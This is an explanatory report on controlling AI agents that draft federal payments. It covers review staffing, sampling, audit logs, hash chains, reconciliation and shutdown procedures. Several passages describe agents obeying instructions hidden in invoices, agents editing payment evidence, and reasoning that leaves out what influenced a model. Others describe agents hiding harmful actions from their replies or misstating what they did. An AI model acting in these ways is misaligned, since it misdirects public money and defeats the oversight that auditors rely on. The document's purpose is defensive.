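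In both experiments, errors were common. An agent that drafts payments well will make few errors, and rare errors are harder to spot. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using a simulated baggage check without AI. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

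Payment reviewers may do better than these results suggest, because the correct amount is usually written on the invoice and comparing two numbers is easier than interpreting a scan, as a radiologist must. But they will do better only if they take the time to open the invoice.

### How many reviewers an agency would need

Suppose an agency's agents draft 50,000 payments a day, and a person takes 30 seconds to review each one. A reviewer who works for eight hours without a break gets through 960:

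$$\frac{8 \times 3600}{30} = 960, \qquad \frac{50{,}000}{960} \approx 52.1$$

At 30 seconds per payment, the agency would need just over 52 reviewers to check 50,000 payments a day, and more to cover breaks and leave. A large agency could hire that many people, but 30 seconds is hardly enough to open an invoice and compare it with the draft. The independent team in Columbus reviewed 1,500 vouchers a month with the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff, or about 11 per person per working day. At that pace, 50,000 payments a day would take about 4,500 reviewers. The Columbus vouchers were for complicated defense contracts and averaged about $92,000 each, and simple invoices would go much faster. Still, a 30-second review is almost 90 times as fast as the Columbus team's and is clearly a different kind of check.

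If one draft in a thousand is wrong, the 50,000 drafts contain 50 errors, so each of the 52 reviewers sees about one a day among 960 payments that look correct. In the baggage experiment, the rarest targets were ten times as common as these errors. If the reviewers miss 30 percent of the errors, 15 wrong payments go out every day.

### Ways to review fewer payments

The usual solution is for people to review some payments closely and the rest less closely or not at all. Each way of doing this leaves a different gap.

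| Method | What a person examines | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| By batch | The total, the number of payments and any unusual patterns | Errors that leave the totals looking normal, such as a wrong bank account |
| By amount | Every payment above a threshold | Small errors, including many copies of the same one, and invoices split to stay under the threshold |
| By risk score | The payments that software rates as most suspicious | Errors that look ordinary to the scoring software |
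| By random sample | A few payments chosen by chance | Nearly all individual errors |
| With planted errors | Normal work with some deliberate mistakes added | Errors of a kind that nobody thought to plant |

Batch approval takes the least work. The officer can notice that a run is twice as large as last month's, but by signing mostly vouches for the process that built the file, so software should check each line before the officer signs.

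Requiring a second approval only for payments above a threshold, as the Columbus proposal would have done, protects the most money for each hour of work. But anyone who learns the threshold can stay below it. If it is $10,000, a dishonest supplier could split a $30,000 invoice into four. The software should therefore add up payments to the same payee and to the same bank account over a month, and send them for review when the total passes the threshold.

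A risk score lets reviewers spend longer on fewer payments. The same 52 people could spend ten minutes on each of about 2,500 payments, or 5 percent of the total. If, for illustration, 40 of the 50 errors fall within that 5 percent and reviewers catch 90 percent of those, they would stop 36 errors and let 14 through, almost the same result as spending 30 seconds on every payment. This result depends heavily on the score. If a fraudster learns which payments the software scores as normal, or if the scoring model misses the same errors as the drafting agent, the worst errors will be in the 95 percent that nobody reviews.

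A random sample of the same size would contain only two or three of the 50 errors, so it would stop very few wrong payments. But neither an agent nor a fraudster can predict which payments it will include. It would also quickly reveal a rise in errors. If a model update raised the error rate to 2 percent, the sample would contain about 50 errors on the first day. Agencies that use a risk score should add a random sample to find out what the score misses. But only a statistical sampling procedure within GAO's limit, and not selection by risk alone, protects the certifying officer from liability for payments that nobody examined.

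An agency can test its reviewers by planting errors in the payments they check. Airport security does the same by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If 20 of each reviewer's 960 daily payments contain planted errors, errors make up about 2 percent of the work instead of 0.1 percent, which should keep reviewers more alert. The agency can also estimate how many errors each reviewer catches. A reviewer who finds 70 of the 100 errors planted in a week has a true detection rate of roughly 61 to 79 percent, provided the planted errors resemble real ones. If the agency plants only wrong totals, it won't learn whether reviewers notice a wrong bank account.

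The agency should run these tests in its own review software before the file reaches the certifying officer, and have a program remove every planted payment whether or not a reviewer caught it. Otherwise, a planted payment that the reviewer missed would become an actual improper payment.

The method also depends on what reviewers can do with a draft. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. A reviewer who edits the drafts of a very accurate agent may therefore add mistakes. Reviewers should return a doubtful draft with a reason, and someone else should approve the corrected version.

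### Letting agents release small payments

There is a reasonable economic case for letting agents release small routine payments without a human approval. Suppose a review costs $c$, the agent makes a mistake in a share $e$ of payments, and the reviewer catches a share $r$ of the mistakes. If the agency loses the full amount of each wrong payment, review pays for itself only when the payment is larger than:

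$$A^{*} = \frac{c}{e\,r}$$

At $60 an hour, 30 seconds of review costs 50 cents. With one error per thousand payments and reviewers who catch 70 percent of them, $A^{*}$ is about $714, so reviewing a $200 payment would cost more than it saves. The true threshold is higher because agencies recover some wrong payments. Removing small payments from the queue would give reviewers more time for large ones.

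Existing practice offers some support. Agencies have long been able to check only a sample of small vouchers, and the Columbus office let software pay nearly half its invoices. Under "fast pay", which GAO's 2000 guide describes, agencies could pay invoices of up to $25,000 before confirming that the goods had arrived. They checked afterward, and suppliers had to agree to replace anything that was wrong. For very small purchases in emergency operations, the DoD rules let commanders combine duties that are normally separate, but they must try to reduce the added risk, for example through reviews after payment.

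PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports that Heath Tarbert of Circle, which issues a digital currency, told a House committee in September that AI agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock. Circle would profit from such systems. Lawmakers asked what identity controls the systems would need.

An agent can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone arrives at work, but the economic case treats each mistake as separate. If an agent paid 10,000 invoices of $200 twice in one night, the loss would be $2 million, although no single payment would have been worth reviewing. Fraudsters would also send more false invoices below the threshold once they knew nobody looked at them, so the error rate wouldn't stay at one in a thousand. Checking afterward has a poor record too. At one agency that used fast pay, an inspector general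 found that 10 percent of the invoices paid over five months had incorrect or missing support. Missing paperwork makes a wrong payment harder to find, though it doesn't prove that a payment was wrong.

An agency can get the savings without letting an agent release payments. The Columbus office's software paid invoices after fixed checks, and GAO expected in 2000 that full automation would let systems verify every delivery before payment. An agency could let an agent draft small payments and use fixed-rule checks to decide which ones go forward. A certifying officer would still certify the batch, as the law requires, and would be responsible for the decision to rely on those checks.

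A daily limit in the payment software would cap the loss, so officials could decide in advance whether the maximum is acceptable. For example, if the limit is $50,000 and a later check finds problems within three days, the agency could lose at most $150,000 before noticing.

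## Access logs that can serve as evidence

GAO could check whether employee B had changed any payment data at Treasury because the payment systems had logged what B's account did. An agency will need the same kind of record for an AI agent, and may need it long after the event. Suppose a supplier complains in August that it hasn't received a payment since early June, and an investigator finds that an agent changed the supplier's bank account on June 2. The log has to show who asked for the change, what the agent had read, which account number it replaced, and who approved it. The log also has to be credible to someone who suspects the people running the system.

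### What the AU controls require

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST SP 800-53) covers logging in its audit and accountability (AU) family of controls. AU-3 requires each entry to record the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything involved. An entry could satisfy AU-3 by recording that an agent successfully changed supplier 302's bank account in the supplier file at 14:32 from a particular server. But that entry would look the same whether a clerk had asked for the change or the agent had obeyed text hidden in an invoice. An enhancement, AU-3(1), lets agencies require additional information of their choosing.

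AU-6 requires agencies to review their logs for unusual activity and report what they find. Each agency decides how often to do this and what counts as unusual. One enhancement calls for analyzing the full text of privileged commands, including their parameters, on a separate system. This is useful for reviewing agents' activity because a thousand calls to the same tool may differ only in the account number.

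AU-9 protects logs and logging tools from unauthorized access, changes and deletion. NIST warns that people with privileged access to a system under audit may block the audit or alter its records. AU-10 requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, "or process acting on behalf of an individual", performed certain actions. The wording fits agents, although NIST leaves the list of actions blank. *Audit and Accountability*, from FedRAMP, the program that assesses cloud services for federal use, lists adding, modifying, deleting, approving, sending or receiving data. That covers nearly everything a payment agent would do except viewing records.

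AU-11 requires agencies to keep logs for as long as they need them for audits, investigations or legal requests, but does not specify a number of months.

Some of the strongest protections are only in the high baseline: AU-10 and the AU-9 enhancements for storing logs on a separate system and protecting them cryptographically. An agency that rates an agent's platform as moderate would have to add all three.

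### The replacement for M-21-31

For nearly five years, agencies got their retention periods from OMB's *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), or M-21-31. It required them to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. Business applications had to record which financial records each user opened. Agencies also had to send an alert almost immediately if logging stopped unexpectedly, and check closed log files for changes throughout the retention period.

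OMB rescinded M-21-31 on May 22, 2026, when it issued M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. OMB wrote that keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. GAO had reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies missed the deadline for M-21-31's top logging level.

Under M-26-14, logs must be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. They must let an agency determine which identity performed an operation, which records it opened, changed or destroyed, and how much data an incident affected. They must also show changes to anyone's privileges, such as the mistaken grant of write access at Treasury.

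One year is a short time to keep payment logs. Employee B's access ended on February 6, 2025, and GAO published its report on April 28, 2026. If Treasury had kept B's logs for only a year, it would have lost them nearly three months before the report came out. OMB says its minimum doesn't override longer retention periods in other records rules, so an agency should keep an agent's payment logs at least as long as the payment records themselves.

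The new requirements also take effect gradually. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the accompanying technical guidance, the Logging Reference Architecture, on August 20. Agencies' logging plans were due on November 18, according to *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026). Agencies have until early July 2027 to reach the "Advanced" level, the first at which OMB expects them to hash their logs regularly to detect changes.

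Barmettler (2026) notes in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* that an agency can reach the Advanced level with only three months of searchable logs and still violate the six-month minimum. Barmettler's company sells help with these rules, but both figures appear in OMB's memo.

### What an agent adds to the record

According to Barmettler, CISA tells agencies in its guidance to log AI systems' prompts and outputs, agents' decisions and actions, and the models' lineage. HITRUST, which certifies companies' security, similarly requires logging the exact input and output, the time, the user account, the origin of the request and the model version.

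A payment agent's log needs to record more than the prompt and output, which don't show what happened in the payment system. Each entry should also identify the tool the agent called and the arguments it supplied. Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the minimum log fields in a current draft standard for agent authorization include the action requested but not details such as the recipient. A log entry showing that an agent changed a bank account is of little use without the account number.

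Here is a complete entry for the June 2 change. Adams, a supplier records clerk, asked an agent to make the change, and Singh, a colleague, approved it.

| Field | Sample entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and time | Number 48213; June 2, 2026, 14:32:07 UTC | Log server |
| Event and system | Change of bank account in the supplier file; request came from agent server 12 | Supplier file |
| Person | Adams, supplier records clerk | Authorization server |
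| Agent | Records agent 2, acting for Adams | Authorization server |
| Request | R-7741: "Update the bank account from form 88" | Agent software |
| Model and instructions | Model version 5.1; instructions version 14 | Agent software |
| Input read | Form 88, with the hash of the file | Document system |
| Tool and arguments | `update_bank_account`; supplier 302; new account ending 7734 | Supplier file |
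| Permission | Token T-9023; one change to supplier 302; expires 14:40 | Authorization server |
| Approval relied on | A-619; Singh approved this supplier and account at 14:29 | Approval system |
| Result | Succeeded; replaced account ending 2250 | Supplier file |
| Hashes | The previous entry's hash and this entry's own | Log server |

The model and instruction versions let an investigator find other changes that the same faulty version made. The hash of form 88 proves which version of the document the agent read, if the agency has kept a copy. If the agent had also opened an invoice with hidden instructions, the invoice would appear in the same row, so the investigator would know to check it.

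No single system holds all of this information, so the log server has to combine records from several systems using the request number. This also helps the logs serve as evidence, because a dishonest administrator would have to alter several systems to keep a false account consistent.

Evidence of an approval should come from the system that recorded it, not from the agent. In Zhao's invented example, an agent emails a document to a reporter. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the authorization server has no matching approval. The firm had claimed that a person approves every external email, and this email disproves the claim if the server's log is complete. If the server had lost its records for that hour, nobody could tell whether a person had approved the email.

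### When one party acts through another's session

Logs usually record which account was signed in, but that account may not belong to the person directing the work. This made employee A's "over the shoulder" viewing at Treasury hard to trace. An agent that shares Ortiz's login creates the same problem. Giving the agent its own account only partly solves this problem, because a simple log would then identify the agent but not Ortiz.

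A delegation chain closes the gap by recording each party in order. Suppose Ortiz asks invoice agent 4 to resolve a mismatch, and that agent asks records agent 2 to look up the supplier. The supplier file should log the request as:

```
Ortiz > invoice agent 4 > records agent 2
```

Each link should include the number of the token that authorized it, so that an investigator can confirm the chain with the authorization server. The supplier file's log should record the whole chain, even if access depends only on Ortiz and the last agent. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a bad lookup wouldn't be able to tell which agent requested it.

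The same method would work for people. A Treasury employee who opens a payment system to show data to a colleague could first enter the colleague's name and the reason, and the system could attach both to every record it displays. This depends on the employee being honest, but it is better than having no record.

A chain shows whose authority an agent used. It can't show who was at the keyboard if Ortiz left a computer unlocked. It also can't cover records that an employee pastes into an agent's chat window. For those, the agent's software would have to log the pasted text, and an investigator would have to match it to the record by content and time.

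### The agent's explanation and the recorded tool calls

Some advice on AI logs, including TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, recommends recording the model's reasoning. An agency should keep this reasoning if it can get it, because an agent may write that it is following an instruction it found in an invoice. But the reasoning is also model output, and it may leave out what influenced the agent.

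In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions that contained a hint about the answer, then looked at cases in which the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention such influences more often. However, in the 2026 competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attackers still got agents to leave harmful actions out of their final replies.

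An explanation can also be a simple mistake. Replit's coding agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that he couldn't restore his deleted data.

A recorded tool call is better evidence than the agent's own explanation because the system that received the call can log it independently. Suppose the agent writes that it "updated the account after the supplier's details were verified", but the approval field is empty. The investigator should conclude that the agent changed the account without approval, and treat the explanation as a lead about why. Tool calls don't show what caused the agent's behavior. The best evidence of the cause is usually the input. Staff can give the same model the same documents several times, with and without the suspicious paragraph, and see whether the behavior changes.

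CISA's logging guidance treats AI outputs as derived data, not as authoritative records of events, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. CISA wrote this about AI tools that analyze logs, but the reasoning applies equally to an agent describing its own work. If an agent summarizes the logs for an investigator, the agency should therefore keep the original entries and link the summary to them.

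### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. They ordered 35 transfers, totaling about $951 million, from the bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York through SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million, and stopped the rest. Bangladesh Bank recovered $20 million that had gone to Sri Lanka, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and much of it disappeared through casinos.

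The thieves also interfered with the bank's record of its own transfers. That April, researchers at BAE Systems, a British defense company, analyzed malware they believed the thieves had used. The malware changed two bytes in a file in the bank's SWIFT software so that the software ignored a failed security check. It could then delete the records of particular transfers from the message database and alter the balances that staff would see.

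The software also printed a paper copy of each message, which should have served as a second record. The malware could intercept these messages and send altered versions to the printer. On Friday, February 5, staff found that the printer wasn't working and assumed it was an ordinary fault. They got it running again the next day, and it printed questions from the New York Fed about the payments, but by then it was the weekend in New York.

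The database and the printouts both came from the system that the thieves controlled, so neither could be used to verify the other. The thieves couldn't alter the New York Fed's record of the orders it had received. No AI agent was involved, but an agent with write access to a payment database could also change a payment and then edit the evidence, by mistake or because an attacker had manipulated it.

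### How a hash chain exposes an alteration

A hash chain makes it harder to edit a log unnoticed. Each entry contains a hash, the short fingerprint described earlier for signed payments, calculated from the entry's contents and the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ i,\ m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the content of entry $i$. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate computer, builds its log this way using SHA-256, a standard hash function. A checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first break.

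SHA-256 produces values too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a much simpler function. Multiply the previous hash by 31, add the last four digits of the new bank account, and keep the last three digits of the result:

$$h_i = (31\,h_{i-1} + m_i) \bmod 1000, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

Suppose the log has three entries, each recording a change to a bank account. Someone later edits entry 2, replacing the fraudulent account number ending in 7734 with the supplier's real one, which ends in 2250.

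| Entry | Account in the original | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4821 | 821 | 821 |
| 2 | 7734 | 185 | 701 |
| 3 | 1096 | 831 | 827 |

If the person edits only the account number, the checker calculates 701 for entry 2, finds 185 in the log, and reports a break. If the person also replaces 185 with 701, entry 2 passes, but the checker then calculates 827 for entry 3, finds 831 in the log, and reports the break there instead.

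The person could recalculate every hash to the end of the log. The altered chain would then be consistent and end in 827, so the checker would find nothing wrong. The only remaining evidence would be a copy of the original last hash, 831, stored somewhere the person can't reach. Storing that copy elsewhere is called anchoring, and it is essential to the method. The copy would also show that someone had deleted entry 3, which the checker would otherwise miss because the first two entries still form a valid chain.

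An anchor protects only the entries that existed when the system made it. If the log server sends out its latest hash once an hour, somebody who controls the server could rewrite up to an hour of recent entries. A shorter interval would be sensible for payments, which can leave within minutes. Hashes are tiny, so sending them more often adds little load.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the agent's software records the wrong approver, the chain preserves the mistake. The chain also can't reveal an event that no system logged, because an omitted entry leaves no gap. An agent that changes a bank account through an unlogged database connection would leave the chain intact. Zhao therefore separates integrity (nobody has altered the entries) from completeness (the log contains every event). Testing completeness requires a second record that the agent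 doesn't write.

### Keeping the log out of reach

If an agency keeps a log on its own servers, outsiders may still have to trust the agency. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) identifies this problem in append-only logs, which accept new entries but no edits, when the operator controls the log. The paper proposes anchoring hashes in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. For a federal agency, a simpler choice would be to send each hash to its inspector general, who would learn nothing about taxpayers from the hashes but could still detect a later change to the log.

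The full log should be on a separate server run by an office that manages neither the agent nor the payment system. The agent should have no account on that server. The payment system's account should only be able to add entries, so that an intruder who took it over could write false entries but not remove earlier ones. AU-9 has enhancements for storing logs on write-once media and for requiring two people to approve any deletion. The employee responsible for the agent should not be one of the people who can approve a deletion.

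This arrangement would have preserved evidence of what happened before the thieves took control of Bangladesh Bank's software, but it might not have recorded the fraudulent orders, because the malware could have stopped the software from reporting them.

A log server can also fail or fill up. AU-5 requires an alert when this happens, but lets each agency choose what to do next. NIST's examples include shutting down the system, overwriting the oldest entries and ceasing to record new ones. The last two would be dangerous with an agent, which could make thousands of unrecorded changes before anyone answered the alert. It would be safer for the supplier file to accept a change only after the log server confirms it has stored the request. If the server fails, the agent's requests wait in a queue. This could delay payments, so the agency would need a backup log server and a procedure for employees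 to handle urgent payments themselves.

When a supplier runs the agent, some records will be on the supplier's servers. OMB's memo covers systems that other organizations operate for an agency. The contract should therefore require the supplier to send its records to the agency's log server as they are created, since the agency may later have to investigate the supplier's mistake.

### Volume, storage and taxpayer data

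An agent can produce far more log data than a clerk. Suppose an agency's agents draft 50,000 payments a day and make ten tool calls for each one. At 2 kilobytes per log entry, that is about 1 gigabyte a day, which is easy to store. If the agency also keeps all the text going into and out of the model, at an average of 100 kilobytes per call, the total rises to about 50 gigabytes a day, or about 18 terabytes a year.

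Much of that text is repetition, because agent software often sends the model the whole conversation again at each step. An agency can store each document and each version of the instructions once, and record only their numbers and hashes in the log entries. It must then keep the documents for as long as it keeps the log. If someone deletes form 88, an auditor can use the hash to check whether a copy is genuine, but not to recover what the form contained.

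Help Net Security reports that CISA advises agencies to decide which logs they need immediately and which can wait, because searchable storage costs more than archives. An agency could keep tool calls, approvals and changes to bank details searchable for several years, and move the full model text to an archive after six months. It should be more careful about discarding records of successful reads, which would be the main evidence in a case like Littlejohn's, even though they make up most of the log volume and look unimportant.

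Logs that record an agent's inputs also contain taxpayer data. A complete record of an agent's work on identity theft cases would include tax returns, letters and copies of identity documents, and might be easier to steal than the original files because it would hold them all in one place. NIST recommends limiting the personal information in logs to what a privacy assessment has found necessary. But another NIST enhancement calls for recording the search terms that users enter in databases of personal information, and those terms often include names. An agency should still log the search terms, because an investigator would use them to recognize an improper search.

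A better solution is to separate the facts about an event from its sensitive contents. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents and calculates each entry's hash from a fingerprint of the contents. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted contents but keeps the entry. An auditor can still verify the hash chain and see that an agent opened a record and whether the system allowed it.

Because there are only a billion possible nine-digit Social Security numbers, a computer could quickly hash them all and find the one that matches the fingerprint. To prevent this, the agency should include a secret key in the calculation and store the key separately from the log. It also needs a reliable way to decrypt the contents until the retention period ends, or its investigators could be unable to read their own evidence, like those at the Social Security Administration.

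Most people who use the logs don't need the contents. A reviewer looking for unusual activity can work from the times, tools, record numbers and last four digits of account numbers. Only an investigator with a specific case should be able to decrypt the rest, and the log server should record each time someone does.

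## Reconciliation, stopping payments and testing the controls

Reconciliation supplements the log of an agent's actions by checking where the money went. It can find a wrong payment whether the agent made a mistake, obeyed an instruction hidden in an invoice or worked for a dishonest employee.

### Matching certified payments to money sent

A reconciliation program takes the list of payments that certifying officers approved and the list that Treasury sent. It pairs them by number and compares the payee, bank account and amount. If $C$ is the set of certified payments and $D$ is the set of disbursed ones, with all those details included, an employee has to look into everything in:

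$$D \setminus C \quad \text{and} \quad C \setminus D$$

The first set contains payments made without a matching certification, and the second contains payments that did not go out as certified. A payment altered after certification appears in both.

Suppose an agency certifies four payments:

| Payment | Certified | Disbursed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401 | $4,800 to account 2250 | $4,800 to account 2250 | Match |
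| 402 | $1,200 to account 4821 | $1,700 to account 4821 | Overpaid by $500 |
| 403 | $2,500 to account 1096 | $2,000 to account 1096 | Underpaid by $500 |
| 404 | $900 to account 3310 | $900 to account 7734 | Wrong account |

Both lists contain four payments totaling $9,400, so checking only the count and the total would miss the three errors. Finding them requires a line-by-line comparison.

The agent must not be able to write to both lists. Even then, the comparison misses anything that went wrong before certification. For example, a fraudster's account number already in the supplier file would appear in both lists. To catch this, the agency can compare its payments with suppliers' statements of what they have received and are still owed.

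Two systems may also describe the same payment differently. The Treasury Office of Inspector General compared PAM and SPS records for 77 payment schedules and found that the payment type differed in 8. SPS offers 27 types and PAM only 14, so a payment could be "miscellaneous" in one and "vendor" in the other. Officials could not clearly explain why the lists differ, but they said the field has no effect on who gets paid or how much.

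They are probably right that no money went astray. But if a tenth of all schedules differ in this way, an automated comparison that included the field would have raised more than 5,000 false alarms in the two months the auditors sampled. Staff would soon ignore them. Treasury could avoid the false alarms with a fixed table that translates each SPS type into a PAM type.

### Duplicates and invalid taxpayer numbers

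The six duplicate schedules in Treasury's international system, worth nearly $300,000, would be easy for an automatic check to catch. The Fiscal Service agreed to block repeated schedule numbers but blamed the office that had certified the duplicates. The inspector general replied that the Fiscal Service needed its own control too, since OMB tells agencies not to rely on "pay-and-chase", or paying first and recovering the money later.

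If the payment system responds slowly, an agent may treat its first attempt as failed and submit the same invoice under a new schedule number. A block on repeated schedule numbers would not catch this duplicate, so the agency's software should also compare the supplier, invoice number and amount with earlier payments. It should hold close matches for an employee to review, because a second payment of the same amount may be legitimate, such as next month's rent.

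In two months, PAM sent out more than 560,000 payments with clearly invalid taxpayer numbers, totaling roughly $23 billion, the largest figure in the audit. An invalid number doesn't make a payment improper, because the right person may still have received the right amount. The auditors classed these payments as "unknown", OMB's term for payments that an agency lacks the documentation to judge as proper or improper.

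Treasury uses the numbers to find payees who owe money to the government and withhold some or all of their payments. It can't do that for someone listed as 999-99-9999. The gap was bigger for international payments. The Fiscal Service had not compared any payment through ITS.gov with its debt records since the system began in 2004. At the auditors' request, it checked about two months of payments from three agencies and found over 13,000 payments, worth more than $18 million, to people with recorded debts. Not all of those debts were eligible for withholding, so Treasury should have withheld less than the full amount.

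Treasury has begun checking whether payments include a taxpayer number in a valid format. This will catch letters and repeated digits, but if an agent misreads one digit, the number will usually still pass. Comparing the number with the payee's name would catch more of these errors.

### Screening against Do Not Pay

Federal agencies, and states running federally funded programs, can use Treasury's free Do Not Pay service to check a recipient's identity, eligibility and bank account before paying, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *About Do Not Pay*. Its data covers people who have died, organizations ineligible for payments, and invalid bank accounts. An agency can send a file of payees or have its software query the service directly.

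In fiscal 2024, only 4 percent of federal programs had completed the legal requirements for access to all of Do Not Pay's databases, according to Treasury's congressional testimony (Miskell, 2026). Treasury's October announcement, which Newsroom America published as *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026), puts the figure for fiscal 2026 at 99 percent. Both figures measure access, and a program with access may still not check every payment.

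Treasury now also screens payments itself. In fiscal 2026 it checked more than 1.1 billion payments, worth about $3.7 trillion. It returned about 13,500 of them, worth $175 million, because the payees had died. That is about one payment in 81,000, so this check adds little work for agencies.

The rate seems to have risen sharply during the year. In July, Treasury reported 885 million payments screened and about 4,900 returned, or one in 180,000. The October totals imply a rate of about one in 25,000 after that. Treasury has not explained the increase. It may have improved its data or started screening programs with more deceased payees.

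GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) reports that agencies estimated $186 billion in improper payments for fiscal 2025, more than a thousand times the $175 million saved. Treasury claims $11.7 billion for fiscal 2025, but that figure combines payments that it and Do Not Pay helped prevent, identify and recover across the government. The death records are still clearly useful. GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026) cites Treasury's estimate that fuller records led it to identify and then prevent or recover $113.5 million in improper payments in 2024. Congress made Treasury's access to those records permanent in February 2026.

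The bank account check may be the most useful part for an agency using AI agents. When someone changes the bank details on a Social Security account, the agency's software asks Treasury whether the new account looks legitimate. Justin Marsico, a Fiscal Service official, said this had stopped tens of millions of dollars in fraud (Bracken, 2026, *Fighting fraud at financial agencies is ‘all about prevention’ and collaboration*). The same check could stop an agent that had followed a false instruction to change a supplier's account. The check works best if it confirms who owns the account, because a fraudster's account can be genuine. Treasury's check of account ownership became fully operational on September 30, 2026.

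Screening can also flag the wrong person, such as someone the records wrongly list as dead. Treasury returns flagged payments to the paying agency for review. An employee should do that review, because an agent that can clear flags on payments it drafted can override the check.

### Limits and delays

An agency also needs to be able to stop an agent quickly. The most it can lose before then depends on how fast the agent can spend, how long a fault goes unnoticed, and how long the agency holds payments before releasing them:

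$$L_{\max} = V \times \max(0,\ T - H)$$

Here $V$ is the most money the agent's drafts can send out in a day, $T$ is the number of days until somebody notices the fault and stops the payments, and $H$ is the length of the hold in days. In the earlier example, with a $50,000 daily limit and three days to notice a problem, a two-day hold would cut the maximum loss from $150,000 to $50,000, and a three-day hold would cut it to zero.

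The agency has to hold the payment in its own software, before the payment request reaches PAM. The hold helps only if someone uses that time to run the duplicate checks, Do Not Pay screening and supplier comparisons. Agencies usually have 30 days to pay an invoice, so a hold of two or three days causes them few problems. But a delay in disaster relief or benefits can leave people without money for rent or food, so for those payments an agency would have to rely more on low limits and checks that take seconds.

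Limits should apply to all of an agency's agents together. If each agent may pay $50,000 a day and an employee starts ten copies, the copies can pay $500,000 a day between them. The agency should also cap the number of first-time payees and the total number of payments, since an agent could send thousands of small payments without reaching a dollar limit.

Software can stop an agent automatically when something looks wrong, such as three failed matches in an hour. If the threshold is too low, honest errors will keep interrupting the work, and an outsider could halt an agency's payments by sending a few bad invoices. It is safer to stop only the agent's new drafts and let employees continue with payments they have already checked.

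### Shutting an agent down

Revoking an agent's credentials is necessary but may not stop it at once. Some systems accept a token until it expires without asking whether anyone has revoked it. An agent allowed 600 drafts an hour could create another 100 with a token that has ten minutes left. Payments already in the queue don't need the agent's credentials at all. An agency could work in this order:

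1. Freeze every draft and schedule from the agent that has not yet gone to Treasury.
2. Revoke the agent's tokens and credentials, and those of any agents it created.
3. Stop the software itself, including scheduled jobs and copies on a supplier's servers.
4. Save the logs, instructions and stored notes before anyone restarts or repairs the agent.
5. List every payment and record the agent has touched since the last successful reconciliation, and have employees check them.

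Freezing payments comes first because money is the hardest thing to get back. The agency should rehearse the whole procedure and time it, since the time it takes is part of $T$ in the formula above. The agency also needs employees who can take over urgent payments, or managers will hesitate to stop the agent.

After certifying a payment schedule, an agency may still have a brief chance to stop it. An authorized official at the agency can ask the Fiscal Service to remove the schedule before payment, and a Fiscal Service official approves the removal. The inspector general's auditors examined every schedule that was removed or otherwise went unpaid over three and a half months, and reported no problems with how staff authorized the removals. But agencies can't count on removing a schedule in time, because PAM processes electronic payments so soon after receiving them.

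The chance of recovering a payment depends on how it was sent. Wire transfers and instant payments are final, so the agency can only ask the recipient or the recipient's bank to return the money. Banking rules allow the sender of an ordinary electronic transfer to reverse a duplicate or an error within a few days, but this may fail if the recipient has already emptied the account. The agency that sent the duplicate international payments recovered all the money in 38 days, which was a fairly good result, but a fraudster would move the money on much sooner than that. Citibank noticed its mistake within a day and still needed an appeals court to rule that it could recover about $500 million.

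### How an auditor tests a control

Federal auditors have a standard method for testing whether controls like these work, the Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual (FISCAM). The June 2026 edition, which includes GAO's *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire* as an appendix, separates three tests. Here is how they would apply to a rule that an agent may draft payments but not certify them:

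| Test | What the auditor determines | Question about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Whether the control could achieve its purpose if it worked as planned | Does the rule also stop the employee who directs the agent from certifying its drafts? |
| Implementation | Whether the control exists and is in use | Does the live system refuse when the agent's account tries to certify a payment? |
| Operating effectiveness | Whether the control worked consistently during the period, and who or what applied it | Did the same employee direct the draft and certify the payment at any time this year? |

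A control can be well designed and still fail in operation. ITS.gov had no check for repeated schedule numbers, which GAO would class as a deficiency in design because a necessary control was missing. Staff's handling of the enrollment forms that appoint payment officials was closer to an operating failure. Fiscal Service policy required staff to check that each form was complete, but they accepted 31 of the 66 forms the inspector general tested even though information was missing. Some lacked a signature or a training completion date.

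Under GAO's three objectives for separation of duties, an agency identifies incompatible duties based on risk, separates them where possible, and adds other controls where it can't. An auditor would start by comparing the agency's matrix of incompatible duties with what each account can do and what each employee can do through an agent. GAO's manual also suggests searching for users who have performed combinations of transactions that should be separate. For transactions performed by an agent, the search should use the name of the responsible employee, not the agent's account.

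The manual describes its method as "technology neutral", and its testing chapter has no separate procedure for AI. Most of the method works for agents unchanged. For example, auditors may not rely only on what staff tell them about a control and must also observe it or inspect records of it, and an agent's description of its own controls deserves even less weight than a staff member's account.

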